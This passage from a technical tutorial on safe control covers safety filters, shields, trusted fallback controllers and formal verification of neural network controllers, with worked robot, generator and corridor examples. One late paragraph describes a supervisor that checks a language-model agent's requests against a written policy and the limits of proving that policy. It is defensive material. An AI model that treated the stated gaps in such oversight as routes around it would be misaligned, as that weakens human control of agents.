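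### Shifting a plan and extending it

Suppose a controller has a plan of N actions that satisfies every constraint and ends in an invariant set S. The following steps show that it will also have such a plan at the next step:

1. The controller applies the first action. If the model is exact, the system reaches the second state of the plan.
2. The other N − 1 actions still satisfy the constraints from there and still lead to S.
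3. Because S is invariant, some allowed action u* keeps the system in S for one more step. The controller adds it to the end.
4. The result is again a plan of N actions that satisfies every constraint and ends in S, so the argument can start over.

```
plan now:         u0, u1, u2, ..., u(N−1)        ends in S
plan next step:       u1, u2, ..., u(N−1), u*    ends in S
```

The argument holds only if the model is exact and the constraints don't change unexpectedly. If a new forecast raised the second hour's demand from 170 to 190 MW, even running all three generators would not meet it.

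However, the plan doesn't have to be optimal, and the actions don't have to be continuous. McAllister and Rawlings write in *Advances in Mixed-Integer Model Predictive Control* that results for standard MPC carry over to discrete actions, but that the terminal set needs more careful construction and the states with a feasible plan may form many disconnected regions. A state between two feasible ones may therefore be infeasible.

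### The predictive safety filter

The same argument can protect a system from a network that was trained without any regard for safety. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, place a predictive safety filter between the learned controller and the machine. At each step, the filter solves this problem:

```
minimise    distance between the proposal and u0
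subject to  the model's equations for N steps
            the limits on states and actions
            the last state lies in the terminal safe set
```

If the minimum distance is zero, the proposed action has a safe backup plan, and the filter passes the action unchanged. Otherwise, the filter applies the closest action that has such a plan. In the robot example, it would replace the proposed speed of 4 with 2. A speed of 3 would leave two free cells, but the robot would need three. A speed of 2 would leave three free cells, and the robot would need only one.

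A simple terminal set for the robot is "standing still". From a speed of 2, the robot can stop in two more steps, so a three-step plan is long enough. With a three-step horizon, the filter never allows a speed of 3, even 100 cells from the wall, because the robot could not stop before the plan ends. The short horizon makes the filter overcautious here, but it can make a controller dangerous if there is no terminal set.

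Wabersich and Zeilinger use a weaker condition on the terminal set than the proof above. A known controller must be able to keep the system within its limits forever from any state in the set, but the system may leave the set itself. Step 3 can then fail, so there may be no new plan of full length. In that case, the filter solves the problem again with a horizon one step shorter, and the rest of the last backup plan is a solution. It can keep doing this until the old plan runs out. By then the system is in the terminal set, and the known controller takes over.

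The stored plan can also supply the safe action that a controller such as LNMS needs while its solver is still searching.

In simulation, Wabersich and Zeilinger applied the filter to a controller learning to swing a pendulum from hanging (0°) to upright (180°) without going past 185° or below −60°. The filter looked 20 steps ahead. The controller learned the task in eight attempts, about 30 seconds in total, and the pendulum stayed within its limits throughout. When the learned controller ran without the filter, the pendulum exceeded them. The filter intervened less often as the model, estimated from the pendulum's data, became more accurate. To allow for errors in the model, the filter tightens the constraints, and its guarantee then holds with a chosen probability.

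### What changes when the choices are discrete

Wabersich and Zeilinger designed their filter for continuous actions, which can make the filter easy to compute. For a linear model, the filter is a quadratic program, as *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

Some filters don't need an optimiser while the system runs. In *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, Tabas and Zhang (2021) control batteries and other devices that stabilise a grid's frequency. They first compute a robust invariant set. From any state in this set, some action keeps the grid in the set under every disturbance within stated bounds. A formula then maps each output of the network to such an action. In a simulated nine-bus grid, this controller cost less to run than linear controllers with the same guarantee. But the formula works only if the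 safe actions form a convex region with an interior, so it can't be used for a list of on/off choices, which has no interior.

With discrete actions, the filter becomes a mixed-integer program, and the number of combinations again grows with the horizon. Small corrections may also not exist. A filter can lower a motor's torque by 1%, but a generator is either on or off. If the network proposes A and B when demand is about to rise to 170 MW, the smallest correction is to turn on C, which costs $400.

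A discrete switch can also take a system from a safe state straight to an unsafe one, so there may be no gradual approach for a safety filter to detect. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) presents a two-stage filter for this problem. The filter first checks whether the system could still avoid failure after the proposed switch and, if not, chooses a safe transition instead. It then monitors the continuous input and changes it only at the boundary of the safe set.

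A filter may need binary variables even if every action is continuous, because the safe set is often a union of several simple shapes. Requiring the next state to lie in one of them is an either/or rule, like the one for obstacles. *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (2025) turns such a rule into a mixed-integer program with big-M constraints and warns that the harder versions may be too slow for small onboard processors.

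### Cheaper filters for hybrid systems

A network that computes actions in microseconds loses its speed advantage if the filter that checks them has to solve a mixed-integer program. Researchers at Delft University of Technology have studied this problem for piecewise affine systems, which follow different linear equations in different regions. A car is an example, because its tyres respond less strongly to steering once they slip too much.

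He, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Safe Learning-based Control of Piecewise Affine Systems*, replace the search for the closest safe action with a search along a line. Their method needs a fallback controller that is known to keep the system in the invariant set. It then mixes the fallback action with the proposal:

```
action = fallback + λ · (proposal − fallback),   λ between 0 and 1
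```

The filter picks the largest λ that keeps the next state in the set, where λ = 1 accepts the proposal and λ = 0 applies the fallback. Along a single line, a formula gives this λ using only basic arithmetic, minima and maxima.

The test of the method used a simulated car and a network that imitates an MPC controller. The invariant set was a union of either 30 or 10 simple shapes.

| Filter | Time per step, 30 shapes | Safe runs, 30 shapes | Time per step, 10 shapes | Safe runs, 10 shapes |
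|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 0.21 ms | 100% | 0.18 ms | 97.7% |
| Mixed-integer solver | 84.5 ms | 100% | 44.2 ms | 97.7% |
| Local solver | 8.6 ms | 100% | 8.5 ms | 90.6% |

Without a filter, only 19.5% of the runs were safe. The car's controller acts every 50 milliseconds, so the mixed-integer filter with 30 shapes was too slow to use. The formula was about 400 times faster and gave the same average cost.

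With ten shapes, the exact solver failed as often as the formula, which suggests the invariant set caused the failures. He and colleagues had trained a classifier on sampled states to approximate this set, which they say doesn't guarantee invariance. The 100% figures are therefore test results, not proofs. All the rates are multiples of 1/128, so there were probably 128 runs, and 128 successes wouldn't rule out a failure rate of 2%.

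The line search works here because a steering angle can take any value between the fallback and the proposal. With an on/off choice, λ can only be 0 or 1, so the filter either accepts the proposal or discards it completely.

A later filter, from *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (He, Alan and colleagues, 2025), adds prediction. It starts from a small set of states known to be safe and simulates where a backup controller would take the system. If the system would reach that set without breaking a limit, the current state is safe too. The filter then restricts how fast the margin to each limit may shrink along the predicted path.

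The filter needs binary variables only for the current action, because the backup controller determines the rest of the prediction. In a simulated building with four rooms, the heaters worked in nine different regions and the filter predicted 40 time steps. It needed at most nine binary variables, while MPC with the usual encoding would need 360. The exact filter and a version with the line search both kept two rooms below their limit of 26 °C, and the line search took 10 to 100 times less computing time. The faster version always has an action to return, because the fallback action is always feasible in the model.

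Hybrid systems also have corners, where the margin to the limits has no single slope. In another test, a pendulum started at its limits for both angle and speed. The pendulum broke a limit within 0.05 seconds when the filter used only one of the two slopes, but not when it used both.

### Stopping the solver early

A feasible plan can keep the system within its limits even if it is not optimal, as the shifting argument shows. Under one more condition, it can also keep the control loop stable, meaning the system settles at its target.

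The controller adds a terminal cost to each plan to account for what happens after the plan ends. The condition is that extending a plan by one step inside S must lower the terminal cost by at least the cost of that step. The shifted plan then costs no more than the old plan minus the cost of the action just taken.

Suppose the old plan cost 100 and its first action cost 12. The shifted plan costs at most 88. The optimal plan may cost 80, but if the solver stops at 85, or finds nothing better than 88, the cost has still fallen by at least 12. This happens at every step. Costs can't fall below zero, so if every step spent away from the target has a cost, the system has to approach the target.

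A controller that starts from the shifted plan and never accepts a worse one therefore keeps both guarantees, no matter when the solver stops. McAllister and Rawlings report that such a controller also tolerates small disturbances, even when some actions are discrete. But an important earlier result on this tolerance replaces hard limits on the state with penalties, so a stable system can still cross a limit on its way to the target.

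This doesn't hold for generators, because running them always costs money. McAllister and Rawlings give a weaker guarantee in such cases. If the controller solves each problem optimally, the long-run average cost is no higher than that of the steady operation used to design the terminal conditions.

All this assumes that the solver returns a complete plan when it stops. Whether it does depends on where it stops. Fina and Petersen, whose controller switches between a high and a low limit on the search, compare two kinds of limit in simulated spacecraft manoeuvres. In one manoeuvre, two thrusters must not fire at the same time. If the limit is on the number of branch-and-bound steps, the solver may return a plan in which both thrusters fire together for part of the horizon. If the limit is on the iterations inside each quadratic program, the plan may violate any of the constraints, including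 the equations of motion. With only one iteration per quadratic program, the spacecraft became unstable.

A longer search didn't always help. With low limits of 2, 5, 10 and 20 branch-and-bound steps, the two-thruster spacecraft ended at distances of 5.8, 11.7, almost 0 and 16.8 from its target. With some limits, it kept moving back and forth near the target. Fina and Petersen conclude that when the limit is very small and the spacecraft has to reach its target precisely, the controller doesn't always converge in the way their proof assumes.

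Stopping the solver early preserves recursive feasibility only if its best plan so far assigns whole numbers to the integer variables, satisfies every constraint and ends in the terminal set. A controller can check these conditions quickly and use the shifted plan if any of them fails.

### Relaxing the end of the horizon

A controller can also make the problem smaller before the search begins. It applies only the first action of each plan, so the later on/off choices matter only through their effect on that action. In *Real-Time Nonlinear Mixed-Integer Model Predictive Control With Horizon-Tail Relaxations*, Nurkanović (2026) tests two ways to simplify these later choices, or tail. One fixes them at whole-number values from another source, such as a learned policy, and the other lets them take fractional values. In both cases, the first action remains a whole number.

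Nurkanović tested both relaxing and fixing the later steps, or tail, of the planning horizon on the data-centre cooling plant that Boldocký and colleagues had used for their solver-free network. With three chillers and a 20-step horizon, the controller required whole-number decisions for the first five steps and relaxed that requirement for the other 15. It computed its decisions about 17 times faster than an established solver, and the cost over a simulated 12 hours was slightly lower. With 30 steps, relaxing the tail made the slowest decision 28 times faster than keeping the tail whole-number with the same method, and the cost rose by 0.27%. Fixing the tail led to higher costs because the rounding method produced poor whole-number values.

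In the generator example, a fractional tail can conceal a later problem. Suppose demand falls from 120 MW in the first hour to 15 MW in the second. Only generator C can run at such a low output, so it must already be on in the first hour.

| Second hour | Choice for the first hour | Planned cost of both hours | Can the system meet 15 MW? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-number choices | A, C | $4,450 | Yes, with C |
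| Fixed at "C only" | A, C | $4,450 | Yes, with C |
| Fractional choices | A, B | $3,675 | No |

With fractional choices, the plan is to run 15% of unit A in the second hour. When that hour comes, no feasible choice is left, because A's minimum output is 40 MW and B's is 20 MW. The controller can't shift the old plan forward either, because the plan's next action is fractional.

The planned cost of $3,675 is still a lower bound on the true optimum, and the fixed tail gives an upper bound of $4,450. Nurkanović proves that, under certain assumptions, the distance between two such bounds grows no faster than the square root of the number of relaxed binary variables. One assumption is that the fixed tail works after any first part that the relaxed problem allows. This assumption fails for the generators because "C only" can't follow "A and B".

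These bounds apply to the cost of a single plan and don't show that the next problem will have a solution. The cooling problem also has no terminal set. Its controller solves a quadratic approximation of the nonlinear problem, so even with a fixed tail, a further nonlinear solve must succeed for the plan to be feasible in the full model. If that solve succeeds and the plan ends in an invariant set, the shifting argument applies again.

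A fractional tail needs a different safeguard. *Parallel Explicit Tube Model Predictive Control* (2019) shows, for continuous actions, that an inexact solution preserves recursive feasibility if the permitted states form a robust invariant set and the first step stays inside it. A controller with discrete actions can likewise require its first action to lead into a known invariant set. The robot with five free cells and a speed of 3 would then have to slow down to 2, whatever the rest of its plan contained, and a poor tail could only make the motion less efficient. However, the controller needs the invariant set in advance, and elimination won't find it for a large system such as one with 51 generators, whose on/off statuses alone have more than two quadrillion combinations.

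## How runtime shields differ from solver checks

Elimination does work for small systems, and the designer can store its result as a table listing, for each state, the actions that keep the system inside the invariant set. At runtime, the controller looks up the current state instead of solving an optimisation problem. Researchers call such a component a shield. Like the safety filters in the previous section, it tests whether a proposed action leaves a safe way to continue, but almost all of the computation happens before the machine starts.

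### Building a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a shield from a finite model of the environment and a safety rule. A small example shows the steps. A robot works in a corridor of four cells with a bay beside cell 2:

```
         bay
  1       2       3       4
```

A cart uses the same corridor but doesn't fit into the bay. At each step the robot stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring cell, and then the cart does the same. The two must never be in the same cell.

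The designer first writes an abstraction, a finite description of what the environment might do. Here it consists of the two positions and the fact that the cart moves at most one cell per step. The designer doesn't need to know where the cart is going. The abstraction can leave out anything irrelevant to safety, but it must include every behaviour the real environment could show.

The safety rule becomes an automaton, a small machine that follows events step by step and enters an error state when something breaks the rule. In this example it needs only two states, "no collision so far" and "collision".

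A program then combines the abstraction and the automaton into a game, in which the cart always makes the worst possible move for the robot. There are 16 ways to place the robot and the cart in different cells. Elimination, which works here as it did for the robot driving towards a wall, deletes seven of these states in three rounds. The other nine form the winning region, from which the robot can avoid the cart forever. The shield is the list of actions that are certain to stay in this region:

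| Robot in | Cart in | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Bay | 1, 2 or 3 | Stay |
| Bay | 4 | Stay, move to 2 |
| 1 | 4 | Move to 2 |
| 2 | 1 or 3 | Move to the bay |
| 2 | 4 | Stay, move to the bay |
| 3 | 4 | Move to 2 |

When the robot is in cell 2 and the cart is in cell 4, the shield blocks a move to cell 1. The move can't cause a collision at that step, because the cart can get only as far as cell 3. But cell 1 is a dead end. If the robot waits there, the cart can trap it, and if it heads back to cell 2, the cart can meet it there.

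Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield enforces the rule and blocks as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could then break the rule, whatever the controller does afterwards. The cart might be parked with an empty battery, which would make the move to cell 1 harmless, but the abstraction does not include that information.

The guarantee also depends on the abstraction being right. If the environment does something that the abstraction excludes, the outcome is defined as a win for the controller in the game, because no shield could guard against it. For example, the guarantee would not hold if a cart moved two cells in one step and the abstraction excluded such a move.

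### Rules that depend on the past

Some rules concern a sequence of events, so the automaton needs memory to enforce them. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, up to one litre flows out and, when a valve is open, between one and two litres flow in. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep its position for at least three seconds after each switch. A minimum running time for generators is the same kind of rule.

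The automaton for the tank records how recently the valve switched, and the combined game has 602 states. The resulting shield doesn't let the valve open when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add six litres, enough to take a tank at 94 litres to its limit of 100. An open valve can't close until the level reaches 4 litres, because three litres could drain away before it can open again. Computing this shield took less than a second.

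Solving the game can also show the designer, before deployment, that a set of rules is impossible to guarantee. If the robot in the corridor were allowed to wait in the bay for only two steps, the cart could park outside and no state would be winning.

### What each check needs

Shields and solver checks suit different systems:

| | Shield | Solver check |
|---|---|---|
| Main computation | Before operation | At every decision |
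| Variables | Few, with finitely many values | Possibly thousands, discrete and continuous |
| Work at runtime | Table lookup | From one linear program to a full search |
| Replacement action | Any safe action | Nearest or cheapest feasible action |
| Period covered | Unlimited | The planning horizon, or longer with an invariant set |
| Model required | What the environment might do | Dynamics, limits, forecasts and usually costs |

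The number of states is the main obstacle for shields. A table for the 51-generator system would be far too long to store, even if it left out how long each unit had been running. A solver can check a 72-hour schedule for the same generators with one linear program because it does not list the states.

However, a good abstraction can make a complicated task small enough for a shield. Alshiekh and colleagues applied one to the video game Seaquest, in which a network steers a submarine using only the images on the screen. Their rules specify when the submarine must surface for oxygen and when it may not surface without rescued divers. The shield needs only the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers, not the enemies' positions or the size of the network.

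A table lookup also takes roughly the same time in every state, unlike a solver's search.

Solvers are better than shields at choosing a replacement for an unsafe action. The basic shield substitutes an arbitrary safe action that the designer fixed in advance. In an improved version, the network ranks several actions and the shield executes the first safe one. In the three-generator example with a demand of 120 MW, a shield could list "A and B" and "A and C" as allowed, but it has no cost data to show that the first is $300 cheaper.

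Shields can also be useful because they don't need a cost model. The energy needed to heat the water tank depends on the water level, but the designer doesn't know how. The network can learn this relationship by trial and error while the shield prevents overflows. A solver could also check the limits on the water level, but without a formula for energy use it couldn't find the replacement action that uses the least energy.

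### What a risk threshold promises

A shield that prepares for the worst case can be very cautious. If the designer knows how likely the different events are, a probabilistic shield can permit small risks. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present a tool that calculates a risk for each action in each state:

```
risk(state, action) = sum over all next states of
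                      (probability of that state)
                      × (lowest achievable probability of a violation from there)
```

The shield allows an action if its risk is no higher than a threshold the user chooses. This risk is the probability of a safety violation if the controller acts as safely as it can after that action.

Suppose the cart in the corridor has a 25% chance each of moving left or right, and stays where it is otherwise or if a wall is in the way. The robot is in cell 2, the cart is in cell 4, and the network proposes moving the robot to cell 1. The cart has a 25% chance of moving to cell 3. If it does, the robot's best response is to return to cell 2 immediately, where the cart has a 25% chance of meeting it. The risk of the proposal is therefore 0.25 × 0.25, or 6.25%, so a shield would block it at a risk threshold of 5% but allow it at 10%.

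The 10% threshold applies to each decision separately and doesn't cap the robot's overall chance of crashing at 10%. The robot may visit cell 1 any number of times, and after 20 visits the probability of at least one collision is about 72%.

Even a single decision can exceed the risk threshold. When the robot is in cell 1 and the cart is in cell 3, every action carries a risk of at least 25%. In such a state, Pranger and Könighofer's shield permits the least risky action. A user can also limit the risk calculation to a fixed number of steps, such as 15, which excludes anything that happens later.

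Pranger and Könighofer tested their shields in two small grid worlds, with five training runs per setting. In the first, the agent had a 10% chance of sliding on certain tiles and could end up in lava. With shield thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, it fell in only a few times. An agent without a shield learned to reach the goal reasonably well but kept falling in throughout training. The second world had a patrolling opponent. The shield used a threshold of 0 and assumed that the opponent would make the worst possible moves, which gives the same kind of guarantee as the shield in the corridor. Only the shielded agent learned to reach the goal while avoiding the opponent.

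The tool stores every state individually, so it works only for small state spaces.

A designer may care more about the average damage over a whole run than about the risk of each decision. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives an example in which the best policy within a cost limit takes a risky action half of the time. A classic shield would block that action completely. The *PROSH* method instead gives the agent a risk budget and updates it at every step. It needs no model of the environment because it learns to estimate future costs from experience. Its guarantee is weaker because it limits only the expected cost, and the limit is only as accurate as the learned estimate. An expected cost of 0.5, for example, allows a cost of 1 in half of all runs.

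### Switching to a trusted controller

A table of allowed actions doesn't work for a continuous system, which has infinitely many states. The simplex architecture, an established design in control engineering, adds a second controller that is simple enough to verify. Engineers identify a region of states from which this trusted controller always keeps the system safe. The learned controller operates inside the region, and a monitor switches to the trusted one before the system can leave it. The trusted controller then usually runs until the system is well inside the region again. The monitor switches between controllers rather than correcting single actions.

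Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar design that makes a new choice at every step. For a network that balances a pendulum, they search for a simple formula that imitates it and find

```
action = −12.05 · angle − 5.87 · angular speed
```

A solver then looks for a function E of the pendulum's state that is positive in every unsafe state, is zero or negative in every starting state, and never increases while the formula is in control. If such a function exists, a pendulum that starts with E at or below zero stays there and never reaches an unsafe state. At runtime, the controller applies the network's action if E is at or below zero in the predicted next state. Otherwise it applies the formula's action.

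The proof covers the formula but not the network, which can behave differently, so the monitor has to keep running. Zhu and colleagues report that the monitor typically adds no more than a few per cent to the running time.

Relying on a trusted controller can be expensive. In the generator example, one that ran all three units would cost $400 an hour more than necessary at a demand of 120 MW. The monitor may also intervene too early, because another controller might safely handle a state that the trusted one couldn't.

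### Masking, replacement and projection

When a check finds an unsafe proposal, the controller needs a rule for what to do instead. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compares three such rules. Masking removes the unsafe actions before the network chooses. Replacement lets the network choose any action and, if that action is unsafe, substitutes a safe one that is either picked at random or supplied by a fail-safe controller. Projection substitutes the safe action closest to the proposal, as a predictive safety filter does.

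In the corridor, with the robot in cell 2 and the cart in cell 4, masking would offer the network only "stay" and "move to the bay". If the network proposed moving to cell 1, replacement could pick either of these. Projection would have to pick the one closer to the proposed move, but neither is obviously closer. Krasowski and colleagues note that discrete actions may have no meaningful distance between them. For generator schedules, the number of changed on/off statuses is a natural measure of distance.

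Krasowski and colleagues tested the three methods in simulation on a pendulum and on a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane under small random disturbances. All three methods used the same invariant set to determine which actions were safe. They trained each version with five reinforcement learning algorithms, using ten random seeds per algorithm.

All the checked versions stayed safe. Averaged over the algorithms, random replacement earned the highest reward on the quadrotor, but it didn't win with every algorithm. The table shows the results for three of them in 30 test episodes, where a reward closer to zero is better:

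| Algorithm | No check | Replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| TD3, continuous actions | −0.90 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

Without a check, the two continuous versions had violation rates of 94% and 95%. The discrete version of PPO had no violations in these episodes without a check and performed slightly better than with one, so there the check brought no measurable benefit after training.

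Projection also intervened more often. With another algorithm, SAC, it changed 52% of the actions, compared with 5% for replacement. Krasowski and colleagues point out that projection tends to choose an action at the edge of the safe set. The system then has less room at the next step, so the next proposal is more likely to be unsafe. Small numerical errors at the edge can also leave the projection without a solution.

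The benchmark is a limited guide to on/off decisions. Both tasks involve keeping a continuous system steady, and the discrete algorithms chose from a list of preset inputs. The masking method for continuous actions also approximates the set of safe actions with a box, which can exclude many safe actions.

For discrete actions, the number of options matters more. Masking has to test every action, which is easy for the 32 combinations the microgrid controller considers each half-hour but impossible for every on/off combination of 51 generators. Replacement needs only one safe action, and a solver can look for one without listing the rest.

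### What the network learns when a checker corrects it

When a shield corrects an action during training, the training program has to determine which action gets credit for the result. Suppose the network proposes cell 1, the shield sends the robot to the bay instead, and the robot receives a reward. If the program credits the proposal, the network learns to propose cell 1. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this because the shield will also replace that proposal with a safe action in operation. But the shield must then stay in place after training.

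The program can instead penalise each proposal that the shield has to correct. This discourages unsafe proposals, but Alshiekh and colleagues say it doesn't guarantee that they stop, so the shield is still necessary.

A penalty gave the best average results in Krasowski and colleagues' quadrotor tests. With discrete PPO and random replacement, the reward was −0.11 with a penalty and −0.13 when the program credited the proposal. Crediting the executed action reduced the reward to −0.42, and the check then changed 82% of the actions. PPO assumes that its training data come from its current policy, but replacement actions don't. TD3 can learn from other policies' actions, and its reward was similar whether the program credited the executed action (−0.18) or the proposal (−0.19).

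Penalties don't always help. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, a robot had to visit two regions of a grid while avoiding a moving opponent. The only version that found the optimal path had no penalty and let the network rank three actions at each step. Ranking also sped up learning, since the network could learn from several rejected actions at once.

A shield can speed up learning by leaving fewer actions to explore. In another experiment, a simulated car learned to drive around a block. The shielded car learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. But an agent that never enters an unsafe state gets no direct experience of one, and Krasowski and colleagues suggest that an unprotected agent may sometimes learn more about how the system behaves.

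### A shield that looks one step ahead

Engineers sometimes use "shield" for a much simpler check. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tests one on simulated transmission grids. A network proposes an action, such as disconnecting a line, and the shield simulates its effect one step ahead. The shield rejects the action if the simulation shows any line exceeding its thermal limit.

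In the main text of Malik's paper, the shield then searches a small set of actions for the one that changes the least, but in the appendix it does nothing. The threshold is 100% of a line's limit in the main text and 98% in the appendix.

In the stress test, a line on a small grid failed and the controller had to keep the grid running for 200 steps. The results are averages over 20 episodes:

| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Rejected actions |
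|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 50.35 | 121% | – |
| Network with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level controller with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the survival time of the ordinary network, but the peak loading still averaged 114%, well above the limit the shield was supposed to enforce. This result contradicts Malik's description of safety as a "runtime invariant" of the design. After a line fails, every available action, including doing nothing, may lead to an overload.

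The two-level controller, in which a high-level policy chooses among a few types of action, did much better. The shield rejected only one of its actions in every four episodes, so most of the improvement probably came from the policy. Testing the two-level controller without a shield would have shown whether it did, but the stress test didn't include that case.

Malik also ran controllers trained on the small grid on a larger one without retraining. On the larger grid, the ordinary network survived all 200 steps without a shield, with a peak loading of 88%, compared with 87% for the two-level controller with its safety check. This test therefore gives little evidence about whether the check is useful.

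The corridor example shows why looking one step ahead is weaker than solving a game. A one-step simulation would accept the move to cell 1, but solving the game rules out that move because cell 1 is a dead end. Solving the game also accounts for every move the environment might make, rather than one predicted outcome. If the shield responds to an unsafe proposal by doing nothing, then doing nothing must also be proved safe.

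Malik names multi-step prediction as future work, particularly for overloads that build up gradually. The simpler check has the practical advantage of needing only a simulator. The larger grid's 59 lines can be on or off in more than 500 quadrillion combinations, too many to solve the full game one state at a time.

### Runtime checks in use

Most of the evidence on shields for physical systems comes from simulation. Krasowski and colleagues found 47 papers on reinforcement learning with hard safety guarantees and described its real-world applications as limited.

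Similar checks exist for language-model agents, which act by running programs and sending requests to online services. NVIDIA describes a system in which a supervisor outside the agent's workspace compares each outgoing request with a written policy. It can, for example, let an agent read data from a service but not change it. A separate tool checks the policy itself before the agent acts. *Policy Prover*, a guide to this tool, describes how it translates the policy into logical constraints and uses the solver Z3 to search for any case in which the policy would permit a dangerous action. If Z3 proves that no such case exists, the policy as written never permits that action. The proof does not show that the supervisor enforces the policy correctly or that every permitted action is harmless. For example, an agent allowed to post to a company's code repository could still post a password there.

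## Verifying the network before it is deployed

Filters, shields and solver checks test one proposed action at a time while the system runs. An engineer can also try to prove, before deployment, that every action a network can give in a whole region of states is acceptable:

```
at runtime:          is the network's action acceptable in the current state?
before deployment:   is the network's action acceptable in every state of the region?
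```

Proving a property of the network before deployment covers infinitely many states, and the controller can then run as fast as the network alone. If the property is false, the verifier can often return a counterexample, a state in which the network's output is a bad decision, so engineers can fix the network before deploying it.

### Encoding a neuron with a binary variable

Take a small network that decides whether generator C runs. A and B are already on and can reach 150 MW together, so C has to run whenever demand is higher. Let x be the demand above 150 MW in units of 10 MW, so that x goes from 0 to 3. The network turns on C if its score is positive:

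```
h1 = max(0, x − 1)
h2 = max(0, x − 2)
score = 0.8 − h1 + 2·h2
```

Neurons of the form max(0, a) are called ReLUs and are very common. Tests at 150, 160 and 180 MW all give a score of 0.8, so the network seems to work.

A ReLU has two cases, on and off, so one binary variable can describe it exactly. For the first neuron, x − 1 lies between −1 and 2, and these limits provide the big-M constants:

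```
h1 ≥ 0
h1 ≥ x − 1
h1 ≤ x − 1 + 1·(1 − d1)
h1 ≤ 2·d1
```

If d1 is 1, the second and third lines force h1 to equal x − 1. If d1 is 0, the first and last lines force h1 to equal 0. With the same constraints for the second neuron, the search for a counterexample becomes a mixed-integer program that minimises the score over x and the two binaries. The minimum is −0.2, at 170 MW. The network leaves C off between 168 and 172 MW, a range that the three tests missed.

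If the constant in the score is 1.5 instead of 0.8, the minimum is 0.5, which proves that C runs at every demand from 150 to 180 MW. The proof covers only this rule. The corrected network also turns on C at 120 MW, which wastes $400 an hour.

Larger networks need one binary variable for every neuron that could be either on or off, and the solving time depends heavily on the limits in the encoding. In *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, Sosnin and Tsay (2024) compared several ways to compute these limits. They trained 100 networks, each with six layers of ten neurons, to imitate an MPC law for a system with four state variables. For each network, a solver then calculated how far the system could move in a given direction in four control steps.

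| Source of the limits | Time to compute them | Time to solve the program | Networks solved within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.03 s | 996 s | 76 |
| Linear programs | 85 s | 272 s | 96 |
| Mixed-integer programs | 1,126 s | 6 s | 100 |

The solving times are averages over the networks that every method could solve. Computing exact limits took more time than it saved on a single program, but an engineer can reuse the limits for every other direction. These networks have only 60 neurons each, and some were still too hard for a commercial solver with 32 processor threads.

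### Bound propagation with branching

A verifier can avoid solving the exact program by calculating a lower bound on the score. The simplest way is interval arithmetic, which computes the range of each neuron from the ranges of its inputs. In the corrected network, h1 is at most 2 and h2 is at least 0, so the score is at least 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. This bound is too low to prove anything because it combines the worst value of h1, which occurs at 180 MW, with the worst value of h2, which occurs only at 170 MW or less.

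The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how it replaces every neuron with a straight line above it and another below it. For the example, the two lines that matter are

```
h1 ≤ 2x/3
h2 ≥ α·(x − 2)          for any α between 0 and 1

score ≥ 1.5 − 2x/3 + 2α·(x − 2)
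```

With α = 0, the bound is still −0.5. With α = 1/3, the terms in x cancel and the score is at least 1/6 everywhere, which completes the proof. The "alpha" in the name refers to this tuning of slopes.

In larger networks, tuning often isn't enough, so the verifier also splits the region and bounds each piece separately. Over a smaller range, more neurons are certain to be on or off, and the lines fit the others more closely. With α fixed at 0, halving the demand range where necessary gives:

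| Demand (MW) | Lower bound on the score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 150–180 | −0.5 | Undecided |
| 150–165 | 1.0 | Proved |
| 165–180 | −0.5 | Undecided |
| 165–172.5 | 0.25 | Proved |
| 172.5–180 | 0.75 | Proved |

This is branch-and-bound again, but it splits on the input instead of on a binary variable. The tool's "beta" part can also split on whether a neuron is on or off.

Alpha-beta-CROWN first looks for a counterexample by gradient descent, because finding one ends the work. It then tries a single bound for the whole region and splits the region into pieces only if that bound fails. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of pieces at once. If time runs out, the verifier returns "unknown".

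The tool has won VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, several times. It also accepts sines, products and divisions, so it can analyse a network together with the equations of motion. But the number of pieces can again grow exponentially with the number of state variables. The tool limits this growth by splitting the variable that affects the bound most and skipping the pieces it has already proved. The worked control examples in the tutorial have only one or two inputs.

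Training can also make a network easier to verify. The bounds change smoothly with the network's weights, so a training program can raise the lower bound directly. For a simulated quadrotor that moves in a plane, Li and colleagues report that this made verification five times faster than training on counterexamples.

### Measuring the distance from an MPC law

Many of these networks imitate an MPC controller that already has a stability proof. That proof can extend to a network if its actions are always close enough to the controller's.

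Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, put the network and the MPC law into the same mixed-integer program. The network uses the ReLU encoding. For the MPC law, the program includes the conditions that an optimal plan must satisfy, with a binary variable for each inequality that records whether it restricts the plan. The solver then looks for the state in which the two controllers differ most:

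```
worst-case error = maximum over all states x of | MPC(x) − network(x) |
```

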